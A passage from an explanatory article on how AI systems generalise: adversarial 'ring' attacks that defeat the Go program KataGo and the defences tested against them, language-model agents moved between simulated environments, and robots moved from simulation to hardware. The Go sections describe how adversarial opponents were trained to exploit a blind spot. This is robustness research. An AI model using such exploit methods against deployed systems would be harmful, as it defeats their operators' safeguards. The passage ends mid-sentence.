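Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the current adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. In each round, KataGo played about 18 per cent of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries, but the final one still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. Every adversary used some kind of ring. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, but a person would find them about equally hard to handle.

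Another adversary that had taken no part in the rounds won 81 per cent of games against the defended KataGo at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. More search helped the undefended KataGo much less against the original adversary, so the defence made search more useful against some attacks. However, the defended version became weaker at ordinary Go, and lost 66 per cent of games to the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. Finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computing as training against them, which limited the number of rounds.

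The third defence was a different network architecture. KataGo used a convolutional network, which evaluates the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that the rule might fail on large groups. A transformer, the design behind most language models, can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play until it reached roughly top-human strength at 32,768 visits. The original adversary, which had not trained against the transformer, won 2.5 per cent of games when the transformer used 512 visits. An adversary retrained against the transformer won 78 per cent when the transformer used 65,536 visits.

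A Go program can therefore have this weakness without using a convolutional network. The result is less conclusive about transformers in general, because this one had only 563 GPU-days of training, compared with about 41,500 for the May 2024 KataGo. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer would withstand the attack. Including the training it inherited from the original adversary, the attack used more than four times as much computing as the transformer.

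KataGo has since released transformer networks. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a 2026 notice from a company that sells Go analysis, reports that they play more strongly and misread complicated fights less often. This is encouraging, but a ring attack exploits a specific kind of misreading, and the notice gives no results against it. The 2024 tests also suggest that only training an adversary against the new networks would show whether they can resist such attacks.

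### Why self-play missed it

Self-play gives a program an opponent that improves along with it, and in idealised forms it provably leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In practice it has the limitation that Suau and colleagues found in their maze: a policy's own behaviour determines which situations it trains on. KataGo would have to build a ring and then face an opponent that surrounds it to learn that the ring is in danger. But the opponent in self-play uses the same network, which also rates the ring as safe and so gives little value to attacking it. The opponent therefore doesn't exploit the mistake, and Wu notes that such rings are normally very rare anyway.

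Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the likely remaining cause after their transformer experiment, but they reach this conclusion by elimination. They didn't train an equally strong program by another method to see whether it would avoid the problem. Lack of practice explains only part of what they found. By May 2024 KataGo had practised on ring positions for well over a year and still lost to a ring of a different shape, so it hadn't learned a rule that covered ring positions in general.

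The proposed remedies address these two problems. Training against varied opponents, instead of one copy, might expose more weaknesses automatically. Finding attacks with less computation would allow training on many more of them, and a program that generalised better would need to train on fewer.

### Worst-case and average-case tests

Let $W(\pi, o)$ be the share of games that program $\pi$ wins against opponent $o$. An ordinary test estimates the average over some distribution $p(o)$ of opponents, and a trained adversary is an attempt to find the minimum:

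$$\text{average case} = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim p(o)}\big[W(\pi, o)\big] \qquad \text{worst case} = \min_{o} W(\pi, o)$$

KataGo won 2.7 per cent of games against the adversary at 4,096 visits, so its worst-case win rate at that setting is 2.7 per cent or lower. A failed attack is much weaker evidence about the worst case, because a better attack may exist. In three of Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, the adversary did poorly and KataGo looked safe, but the final adversary later beat the versions of KataGo from all three rounds. Searching for weaknesses doesn't always require a trained opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which looks directly for settings in which a program does badly.

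These win rates don't measure how often KataGo fails in ordinary play. If a fatal ring came up by chance in one game in 100,000, KataGo's average win rate would fall by at most 0.001 percentage points, but an opponent who could force the ring would still win nearly every game. The true frequency is unknown but was probably low. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before they did.

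KataGo also remains very hard to beat by conventional means. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat it two games to one with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* attributes his first win to more than 50 accurate opening moves and a well-timed attack in the centre. After the match, he said he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with that head start, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Pelrine had beaten an older version of KataGo while giving it nine stones.

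How often a weakness appears in games can also change once people know about it. Before 2022, a ring would have formed mostly by accident, but anyone who has read about the attack can now try to build one. A low failure rate in past games is therefore reassuring only if future opponents have no reason to look for the failure.

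## Language-model agents trained in one simulated environment and tested in others

KataGo and the Atari agents began with random weights and learned a single game. A language model has processed a huge amount of text about shops, kitchens and search engines before it takes its first action, so it might cope better with a task it has never practised. Several groups tested this in 2026 by training a language model in one simulated environment and placing it in others.

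### Training in an environment made of text

In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the model receives a written instruction to buy an item with certain features. It writes its reasoning and then an action, either a search or a click, and the program returns the text of the next page. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the model writes commands to do things such as open a fridge or heat an object. In SearchQA, it receives a question and sends queries to a search engine until it gives an answer. An episode ends when the model finishes the task or runs out of turns, and a program scores the result between 0 and 1.

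Most of the studies in this section use GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several attempts at the same task. If attempt $i$ earns reward $R_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose the model tries a task eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The update makes everything the model wrote in the successful attempts more likely and everything it wrote in the failed ones less likely, including any sensible steps before the mistake. If all eight attempts fail, they get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the task.

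### One environment at a time

Xi and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, with 3 billion and 7 billion weights. As well as WebShop, ALFWorld and SearchQA, they used TextCraft, a crafting game based on Minecraft, and BabyAI, a grid world where the agent has to find and move objects. They trained a separate copy of the model in each environment and tested every copy in all five. These are the 7B model's scores, with the practised environment in bold:

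| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

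Training raised agents' scores by an average of 41.5 points in the environment they were trained in and 3.4 points in the others. The agent trained in ALFWorld improved from 26.6 to 92.0 there but gained an average of only 3.1 points elsewhere. Scores in the other environments rose in 15 of the 20 cases, so training usually helped slightly there.

Agents handled harder tasks in a familiar environment much better than they handled a new environment. Training the 7B model on only the easier half of the WebShop tasks raised its score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

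Agents transferred best between environments that required similar skills. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. In an example from Xi and colleagues, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping instruction into the search bar, while the SearchQA-trained model searched for the important details. ALFWorld was one of the hardest environments to transfer to. It returns "Nothing happens." for every invalid command, so an agent trained elsewhere gets no hint about what to write instead.

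In another example, the copy trained on ALFWorld kept sending nearly the same query on the SearchQA test, got the same results and never found the answer. Ghosh and colleagues' clothing classifier also repeated its mistakes, but it had no memory, whereas the language model's input included a full record of its failed searches.

Training in BabyAI hurt performance the most, lowering the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI gives the agent a list of allowed actions at every step, and the other four environments don't. Xi and colleagues conclude that the model came to depend on the list and then struggled to produce valid actions without it, which would make the list a shortcut.

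That explanation fits the WebShop result but not all the others. The same copy improved slightly on TextCraft and ALFWorld, which don't list the actions either. BabyAI training also raised the smaller 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4 and cut its ALFWorld score from 13.2 to 4.5. Training on a version of BabyAI without the list would test the explanation directly, but Xi and colleagues don't report such a run.

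BabyAI is also an example of narrowing that did no harm in the practised environment. After the 3B model trained on the easy BabyAI tasks, its average attempt fell from 10.8 turns to 4.2, and from 625 tokens (words or parts of words) to 161. Its score rose from 61.6 to 87.3, so the model had mostly cut out wasted exploration.

Training can teach agents habits that make episodes longer, such as searching every time. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning increased unnecessary tool calls because agents became worse at recognising when they already knew enough to answer.

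### Adding a second environment

Further training on WebShop repaired the damage from BabyAI. The copy that had scored 10.3 on WebShop reached 83.6, and its BabyAI score rose slightly. Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model on all 20 ordered pairs of environments. In 13 pairs, the score in the first environment changed by less than 2 points. In the other seven, it fell by between 3.2 and 9.3 points, and four of those seven began with TextCraft. They describe forgetting as minimal, which is accurate for most pairs but not for those that began with TextCraft.

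Earlier training could also make later training less effective. A copy trained on ALFWorld and then BabyAI scored 75.6 on BabyAI, compared with 88.8 for a copy trained on BabyAI alone.

The effect on an environment absent from training was hard to predict. Training on ALFWorld alone raised the BabyAI score from 67.0 to 72.9, and training on WebShop alone raised it to 79.2, but training on ALFWorld and then WebShop lowered it to 49.7. The order of training also mattered, since a copy trained on BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6 on TextCraft, while one trained in the opposite order scored 25.0.

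Training on all five environments, either in sequence or mixed together, gave good results. This helps engineers who know which environments an agent will face, but it leaves no unfamiliar environment to test on.

More recent training recipes use far more environments. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes training first in general tool use, on 10,000 tasks (such as making a playlist in a simulated music service) across 1,000 synthetic environments, before specialised training in coding and search. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) argues, however, that wider coverage doesn't fully explain why agents generalise, and proposes that they handle new tasks by recombining skills they learned in training.

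### A study that found larger losses

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found losses where Xi and colleagues had mostly found small gains. They trained Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B in one environment at a time and tested it in the rest. The four environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and the simulated laboratory SciWorld. Of the model's 18 scores in environments it had not trained in, 16 fell. Training on ALFWorld cut its WebShop success from 34.4 to 15.2 per cent, whereas it had raised the 7B Qwen model's from 28.6 to 34.3 per cent.

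The models' starting points may explain part of this difference. The original Llama model almost never succeeded on WebShop, so Liu and colleagues trained it there for 20 steps before the experiment began. Its score of 34.4 per cent therefore reflected a newly learned skill, and ALFWorld training cut that score by more than half. The Qwen model reached its WebShop score without this extra training.

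A second set of runs supports this explanation. Liu and colleagues first trained a copy of the model to imitate recorded attempts in WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld. Training this copy on ALFWorld then cut its WebShop success only from 38.3 to 30.5 per cent. But its performance in Sokoban, which the recordings left out, became more fragile. Training on WebShop cut Sokoban success from 14.1 to 9.0 per cent in this copy, but left it at about 12.5 per cent in the copy that had not been trained on the recordings.

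The researchers also looked for what makes a good training environment and found that realism was a poor guide. Training on Sokoban, an abstract grid puzzle, preserved other skills better than training on the more lifelike ALFWorld. The environments that best preserved other skills tended to have long tasks and a lot of text to read at each step. The average observation had 3,114 characters in Sokoban and 1,572 in ALFWorld. With only four environments, this pattern could be a coincidence, and Liu and colleagues call the evidence indicative.

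They then tested the effect of the amount of text directly, using a form of domain randomisation that added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the observations in about half of the training episodes. After ALFWorld training, WebShop success was 23.8 per cent with the added details and 15.2 per cent without them. The model had started at 34.4 per cent, so the details only reduced the decline.

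Written reasoning mattered more in some runs. A copy trained on ALFWorld without writing any reasoning before its actions succeeded in 77.0 per cent of tasks there, compared with 73.0 per cent for a copy that wrote its reasoning. On WebShop, however, it succeeded in only 0.8 per cent of tasks, compared with 15.2 per cent for the copy that reasoned. One plausible reason is that a model acting without written reasoning relies on answers it learned in training, while writing lets it work out part of the answer on the spot.

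The copies trained without reasoning were also tested without it, so some of the drop may come from how the model acted during the test and not from what it had learned. Leaving out reasoning also didn't always lower the score. After training on WebShop, the first copy scored 17.8 per cent at Sokoban without reasoning, compared with 12.8 per cent with it.

### Why a sandbox study found broad transfer

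Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report much broader transfer in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*. They trained two models in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer in which a model can run commands, edit files and submit an answer. The training questions were about documents stored in the sandbox, often among irrelevant files. They then tested the models in the sandbox on other subjects.

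| Test | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 32.5 → 53.3 | 41.5 → 42.7 |
| Chemistry | 49.3 → 63.3 | 54.0 → 56.7 |
| Long documents | 10.5 → 17.6 | 23.9 → 36.1 |
| Following instructions | 29.0 → 38.7 | 40.3 → 38.0 |
| Software engineering | 11.2 → 12.8 | 45.0 → 48.0 |

The subject changed between training and testing, but the sandbox and its tools stayed the same, so a model that had learned to navigate the sandbox could use that skill in every test. In the other two studies, the available actions and the format of the observations changed as well, and skill at operating a simulated kitchen is of little use in a shop.

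Much of the 4B model's improvement came from learning to use the sandbox. Before training, it scored 46.0 in mathematics when it wrote out an answer directly, but only 32.5 when it had the sandbox, where it spent about 24 turns per task and rarely did anything useful. So the first 13.5 points of its 20.8-point gain only raised it to the score it already had without the sandbox. The remaining 7.3 points are a real improvement, and its score without the sandbox also rose, to 51.0. The 30B model could already use the sandbox well, and it gained only 1.2 points in mathematics.

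The choice of training tasks still mattered. When Cheng and colleagues trained the 4B model on software problems alone, its software score rose to 17.4, but its mathematics score reached only 36.5 and its physics score fell from 25.6 to 21.2. Training on the document questions raised the mathematics score to 53.3 when the documents were in files, but only to 37.7 when they were in the model's instructions. The model apparently learned something extra from having to search for the files.

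Two more studies report transfer. In *Connect the Dots* (2026), Qwen3-8B trained on puzzle worlds and improved somewhat in domains it hadn't practised. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a 35B model that trained on data from command-line terminals and also improved on search, from 20.2 to 32.0. That model's task was predicting how an environment would respond, which is a different skill from choosing a good action, so its gains don't conflict with the weak transfer Xi and colleagues found.

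### Lost diversity and pass@k

Average scores don't show whether training has removed alternatives that a model might need after a change. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui et al., 2025) reports that entropy falls sharply early in training and that scores level off as it nears zero. Probability becomes concentrated in the same way as in the two-action example. But a fall in entropy doesn't show what the model has lost, because entropy also falls when a model stops making arithmetic mistakes.

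A more direct measure is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If a model makes $n$ attempts and $c$ of them succeed, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

For example, if 2 of 10 attempts succeed, pass@1 is 20 per cent. For pass@3, there are 120 ways to pick three of the ten attempts, and 56 of them contain no success, so the estimate is $1 - 56/120$, or 53 per cent.

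Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose the original model solves one problem in 30 per cent of attempts and another in 2 per cent. After training, it solves the first in 90 per cent and never solves the second. Average pass@1 rises from 16 to 45 per cent. But with 64 attempts, the original model almost certainly solves the first problem and has a 73 per cent chance of solving the second, so training lowers average pass@64 from about 86 to 50 per cent.

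Yue and colleagues (2025) used this measure to argue that reinforcement learning on mathematics adds no new abilities. The trained model's advantage disappears when both models get many attempts, according to the summary of this line of work in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026). Training only raises the probability of solutions that the original model could already produce.

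Zhai and colleagues found a different pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B as a search agent on 200 questions. They tested it on questions that need two searches in a row, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With one attempt per question, the original and trained models solved nearly the same number. With up to 64 attempts per question, the original solved 77 of 100 questions and the trained model solved 81.

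This is weak evidence of new ability. The trained model solved five questions that the original missed, and missed one that the original solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22 per cent of the time. The comparison with imitation is more convincing. A copy that learned from expert solutions to the same 200 questions solved 73. The model trained by reinforcement solved nine questions that this copy missed, and missed only one that the copy solved.

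Failing 64 times also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model that succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts still has a 53 per cent chance of failing all 64. A softmax gives every possible answer some probability, so the difference between a "new" ability and a very rare one is a matter of degree, and it has little practical effect when an agent gets only one attempt.

Other researchers argue that the mathematics results reflect too little training. Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025) reports that longer training on more varied problems let a model solve some that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. This is still disputed, and *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) argues that training has largely failed to push models past the limits of the original. These experiments also don't change the task after training, so they measure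 how many alternatives remain for familiar kinds of problem, but not whether those alternatives would work on an unfamiliar kind.

### Small models and frontier models

These results may not hold for frontier models, the most capable of their time. Xi and colleagues, Liu and colleagues and Zhai and colleagues trained models with 8 billion weights or fewer, and the largest that Cheng and colleagues trained had 30 billion. *State2State* (2026), which tests a training method on models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights, notes that larger models may respond differently because they start with more knowledge, plan further ahead or explore better.

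Cheng and colleagues also gave the sandbox to stronger models without any extra training, and the results suggest that its effect could differ greatly between models. The sandbox cut Qwen3-4B's mathematics score by 13.5 points but raised GPT-5's from 87.8 to 97.9. OpenAI may have trained GPT-5 with similar tools, so this comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of practice. GPT-5's biomedicine score, however, fell from 55.8 to 49.0 in the sandbox.

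### Tasks that are easy to simulate

In a 2026 article, Timothy Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives a broader explanation for where models do well, starting with robots. A robot can learn to walk in simulation because the floor stays still and is easy to simulate. Hammering a nail is harder, because if the simulated forces between hand and hammer are slightly wrong, the robot can learn a technique that fails with a real hammer.

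Lee argues that the same applies to language models. Go, programming languages and Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, all have exact rules. Practice in these fields is almost identical to the real task, and models have advanced quickly in them. Most office jobs involve dealing with other people, whom nobody can simulate accurately, so Lee expects slower progress in those jobs.

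Better simulators would not easily solve this problem. In *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, an earlier essay in the same newsletter, Lee points out that anyone who simulates a rocket launch has to decide which details to leave out. Choosing well requires knowing how real rockets fail, which people learn from real launches.

Lee reports that the best score on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks in fields such as social work and real estate, rose from 47.6 per cent to more than 85 per cent in about a year. He remains sceptical despite this rise. The tasks give a model one document and ask for another, so a high score doesn't show that the model can deal with a client. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) also argues that benchmarks of this kind are a flawed way to predict when AI will be able to do people's jobs.

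Agents trained in worlds containing no real facts are a harder case for Lee. In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Saravana Selvam and colleagues (2026) used a program to generate fictional people, the relationships between them and a short article about each person. Agents had to search the articles to answer questions such as "Who is the sister of the friend of Alice's parent?" After this training, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 44.2 to 64.1 on HotpotQA, a test based on Wikipedia, and from 16.2 to 35.4 on the harder FRAMES test.

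Real training data even had a disadvantage, because it let agents answer partly from memory. Kabra and colleagues tested agents on matching questions about the real world and a fictional copy of it. Before training, the 7B model scored 23.6 on the real questions and 15.6 on the fictional ones. After training in the fictional worlds, it scored 39.1 on the real questions and 40.6 on the fictional ones, so it no longer depended on familiar names. Training on real questions left the gap unchanged or widened it.

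Yet the fictional worlds were accurate in the way that mattered for this task, because the agent searched them as it would search real articles and had to use the result of one search to choose the next. One type of question removed that need by mentioning a detail so rare that searching for the whole question led straight to the right article. Agents that trained on these questions stopped breaking problems into steps and did worse on real questions. Training on real data still worked better for tests built from the same Wikipedia collection as that data.

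A simulator therefore has to require the same skill as the real task, but it doesn't have to look realistic, as the Sokoban results also suggest. This narrows Lee's argument without refuting it. A made-up encyclopaedia can require the same searches as a real one, but a made-up client who reacts differently from a real one may teach an agent the wrong way to negotiate.

Go also shows that an exact simulator isn't enough to prevent failure. Lee cites Go as a task with almost no gap between training and reality, but KataGo trained under the real rules and still lost to the ring attack.

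## Robots and vehicles moved from simulation to the physical world

A simulator can reproduce the rules of Go exactly but can only approximate the physics of a leg pushing against gravel. A robot trained in simulation can therefore face an unfamiliar situation from its first step in the physical world, even in a room that engineers carefully reproduced in the simulator.

### Where simulators go wrong

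A simulator works out how a robot moves from an equation of this form:

$$M(q)\,\ddot q + h(q,\dot q) = S^\top \tau + J^\top \lambda + \tau_{\text{ext}}$$

The left-hand side describes the robot's own body. $M$ represents how its mass is distributed when its joints are in position $q$, and $h$ includes gravity and the forces that arise from movement. The right-hand side contains the motor torques $\tau$, the contact forces $\lambda$ and any outside push $\tau_{\text{ext}}$. The matrix $S$ converts the motor torques into their effects on the joints, and $J$ does the same for the contact forces.

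A simulator can get a robot's **dynamics** wrong, for example by using the wrong weight or centre of mass for a limb. A two-legged robot is a long chain of parts not fixed to the ground, so small errors grow along the chain. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (Bao, Peng and Zhou, 2025) says that measuring these properties accurately is often the most effective first step in narrowing the gap between simulation and reality.

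Engineers also tend to simulate motors that deliver any torque instantly. In a real motor, voltage, current and heat limit the torque, which also takes time to build up. A motor with a time constant of 10 milliseconds delivers 63 per cent of the requested torque after 10 milliseconds and 86 per cent after 20, when a policy that acts 50 times a second chooses its next action. Policies trained without this lag are often too aggressive or badly timed on hardware. Sensors and computers add further delay. A drone flying at 20 metres per second travels 80 centimetres during a delay of 40 milliseconds.

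Contact forces depend on the friction, stiffness and exact shape of the surfaces, and they appear suddenly when a foot lands. Small errors in any of these properties can upset the timing of a gait enough to make the robot unstable. Real ground also changes as it gets worn or wet. The simulator advances in small time steps, and its numerical method for resolving contacts adds further errors.

A simulator can give a policy the robot's exact speed and position, but a physical robot has to estimate them from noisy **sensors**. ANYmal's poor terrain map was an error of this kind. The last source is **events nobody modelled**, such as a part working loose. Adjusting the equation's numbers can't produce these events because it has no term for them.

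### Walking and hammering

Timothy Lee's claim that walking is easier to simulate than hammering makes sense because a walking robot can recover from small errors. If its foot lands slightly wrong, it can correct the error with the next step, and a policy that acts 50 times a second can adjust many times within a stride.

A hammer can twist in the robot's grip, and the blow may last a millisecond or less. In a simulator that advances in 2-millisecond steps, the whole blow fits inside one step, so the simulated result depends heavily on how the program approximates contact. The policy can't correct the blow while it is happening or undo a bent nail afterward.

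This argument comes from mechanics, not from a trial comparing the two tasks. Walking doesn't always transfer well either. Bao and colleagues describe policies that do well in simulation but transfer unreliably to hardware. But they also cite recent humanoid robots that walked outdoors after training in simulation, and the humanoid in *Multi-Gait Learning* needed no further training on the physical machine.

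A reward for walking is also simpler to define. OpenAI points out that a walking robot can earn reward for the distance it covers, whereas a reward for stacking blocks has to account for reaching, aligning, lifting and placing. A simple reward makes a policy easier to train in the simulator, but it doesn't make the simulator more accurate.

### Training across a range of simulators

Domain randomisation is useful when engineers don't know a property's real value. Let $\xi$ stand for all the simulator properties that vary, such as friction, masses and delays. The simulator draws $\xi$ from a distribution $p(\xi)$ chosen by the engineers, and training maximises

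$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; \pi, \xi\right]\right]$$

The inner average is the policy's return in one version of the simulator, and the outer average runs over all the versions. Researchers hope the real world resembles one of these versions.

Suppose a robot falls whenever its speed in metres per second exceeds the floor's friction coefficient, because faster gaits push harder sideways. It can't sense friction, so it must use the same speed on every floor. It receives a reward equal to its speed for crossing a floor and a reward of −0.4 for falling.

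If friction in training is spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.8, the best speed is 0.4. The robot would get less reward at a lower speed, and above 0.4 it would lose more reward from falls than it gained from moving faster. At 0.4 it never falls in training. On a wet floor with friction 0.2 it falls every time, although it could have crossed at a speed of 0.2.

Now suppose the engineers widen the range to 0.2–0.8. For any speed $v$ between 0.2 and 0.8, the average reward is

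$$J(v) = \frac{v\,(0.8 - v) - 0.4\,(v - 0.2)}{0.6}$$

which is highest at $v = 0.2$. The robot now crosses every floor, but it moves at half its former speed on dry ones too.

| Speed on a floor with friction | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on 0.4–0.8 | falls | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Trained on 0.2–0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Trained on 0.2–0.8, no penalty for a fall | falls | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
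| Able to sense friction | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The price of the wide range is caution. Over floors from 0.2 to 0.8, the cautious robot averages a reward of 0.2, while a robot that could sense friction would average 0.5. (A policy that estimates friction from its own first steps could win back some of the difference.)

Training on a wide range of friction doesn't guarantee safety, though. With no penalty for falling, the best speed over 0.2–0.8 is 0.4 again, and the robot falls on a third of the floors. The objective is an average, so a policy can score well despite failing on slippery floors if it earns enough reward on the others. Engineers who want it to cope with friction of 0.2 have to include that value in training and either penalize failure there heavily or give extra weight to the worst episodes, as EPOpt does.

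### A puck and a racing drone

*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), from OpenAI, was an early hardware test of this idea. A robot arm with seven joints had to push a puck to a random target on a table, and it earned reward only if the puck was within 7 centimetres of the target. The simulator varied 95 properties, including the mass of every link in the arm, the puck's friction, the table's height, the time between actions and sensor noise.

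The policy trained for about 100 million steps of 0.04 seconds each, equivalent to 46 days of pushing. This took about eight hours on 100 processor cores. The researchers made little effort to match the simulator to the real arm. When they sent the same commands to the simulated and real arms, the joints followed visibly different paths.

A policy with memory did about as well on the real robot arm as in simulation. A memoryless policy trained without randomisation couldn't do the task on the real arm at all. A third policy had no memory but received the last eight observations and actions as input. It matched the policy with memory in simulation but did worse on the real arm, so their simulated scores did not predict which would transfer better.

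The researchers also retrained the policy while holding one property fixed at a time. Fixing the masses or the puck's friction hurt performance on the real arm. The drop was especially large when they fixed the time between actions or removed the sensor noise, two factors that an engineer randomising only the obvious physical properties would have missed.

Pushing, like hammering, depends on contact forces that are hard to simulate, but a puck that overshoots the target can be pushed back, and the policy learned to do that. It also succeeded about as often when the researchers stuck a packet of crisps under the puck, which changed how it slid. Poorly simulated contact seems to matter less when the policy can see the result of a push and try again. OpenAI reports that the added variety slowed training by a factor of three.

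Drone racing allows much less time for corrections. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that flies at its physical limits and estimates its speed and position using only onboard sensors. Swift won several races against each of three human champions, including the world champions of two international leagues.

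Swift shows that a policy trained by reinforcement learning in simulation can succeed on hardware at high speed. Kaufmann and colleagues combined the simulated training with data they collected in the physical world, so the result doesn't show that simulation alone is enough. The drone's wins on a race circuit also don't show how it would handle a situation absent from its training.

### Picking up objects and opening doors

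*MolmoB0T* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, presents MolmoBot, a policy that learned to handle objects entirely from simulated examples. The paper challenges many roboticists' view that a general-purpose robot arm needs at least some real training data.

MolmoBot learned by imitating 1.7 million simulated demonstrations produced by scripted planning programs, rather than by trial and error. It still faces the sim-to-real gap, so the researchers used heavy domain randomisation, varying the lighting, textures, friction, weights and camera positions. They also added random disturbances to the planners' movements and had the planners retry after failures, so the training data included examples of recovery. Training only on smooth, successful runs would not have addressed the compounding errors described earlier.

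The researchers tested each policy in 120 real pick-and-place trials, in four settings at two institutions. MolmoBot succeeded in 79.2 per cent of them. π0.5, a leading robot model trained on more than 10,000 hours of real-world data, succeeded in 39.2 per cent.

The paper credits the training data for this lead, but the data seems to explain only part of it. The researchers also trained a network with the same design as π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on their simulated data. It scored 46.5 per cent, much better than π0 with its original real-world training, so the simulated data clearly helped. But that score is 33 points below MolmoBot's and only 7 points above π0.5's, a gap that could be due to chance in 120 trials. Much of MolmoBot's lead therefore seems to come from its network, which builds on a different vision-language model and also receives an earlier camera frame.

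Door opening went much worse. A version of MolmoBot that specialised in doors opened 77.7 per cent of them in simulation. On hardware, the robot gripped the handle in 4 of 9 trials and opened the door in 2. If its true success rate had been 77.7 per cent, a result that bad would occur less than once in 1,000 tests. Hardware faults disrupted the trials, so they don't show how much of the drop came from the simulator's errors. But pulling a door open leaves less room for error than placing an object in a bowl, because the robot has to grip the handle precisely and move its whole body in coordination with the door.

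Training on more kinds of objects improved picking in simulation, but real-world performance soon stopped rising. Each real-world score in that comparison came from only 30 trials, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed. More demonstrations helped in both settings.

MolmoBot covers only tasks that the researchers could simulate accurately, with rigid objects and things that slide or turn on hinges, so it doesn't refute Lee's point about hammering. The researchers leave soft objects and tasks with more demanding contact for later work. They also expect that reliable use may require data from the place where the robot will operate.

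In *Where Success Breaks*, Chen, Cao and Shou (2026) trained a robot-arm policy on simulated demonstrations and 50 real ones for each of three tasks, then trained it further with reinforcement learning in a simulated copy of the workspace. One task was to push a plug into a socket with about 3 millimetres of clearance. Over 90 real attempts, the best version succeeded 84.4 per cent of the time in familiar conditions. Its success rate was 72.2 per cent with a different tablecloth and background, dimmer light from one side and objects in random positions.

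A robot can evidently do some tasks that require precise contact after practising in simulation, at least when it starts from real demonstrations. The 12-point drop came from changes that would hardly trouble a person. Chen and colleagues report that their method also beat ordinary PPO, but with this model it led by three or four successes out of 90, too few to be confident that it is better.

### Designs that passed in simulation

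MolmoBot and the puck-pushing policy react to what they observe. A robot that can't react depends much more on an accurate simulator. *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026) tested robots of this kind at MIT. Four coding agents (language models that write and run programs) designed small robots from toy-style bricks, motors and sometimes a 3D-printed part. For each robot, the agent also wrote a fixed schedule of motor speeds. The robots had no trained policy and no sensor feedback, so the program couldn't adjust if a wheel slipped.

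The agents had to get their robots across ten obstacles, including a wall, a gap, a rope and a seesaw, each at three levels of difficulty. They could test and revise a design in simulation up to 30 times and, if they hadn't succeeded, up to 30 more times with a printed part. The researchers then built every design that passed and gave it up to three tries on the real obstacle.

The first version of the simulator used public data about the parts. Fifteen designs passed in it, but none of them crossed the real course in 44 tries. Tyres slipped, joints came apart and gears lifted out of mesh. One of the agents then asked the researchers for measurements and adjusted the simulator until it matched videos of real runs. Some fixes only changed a number, such as the twist a pin could withstand, which was 24.5 newton-millimetres in the simulator but 4.5 in reality. Others required new code, for joints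 that peel apart and chains that skip. Domain randomisation over a wide enough range could have covered the pin's real limit, but it could not have made a chain skip, because the simulator had no code for skipping.

With the corrected simulator, 57 of the 86 designs that passed in simulation also worked in reality, or 66 per cent:

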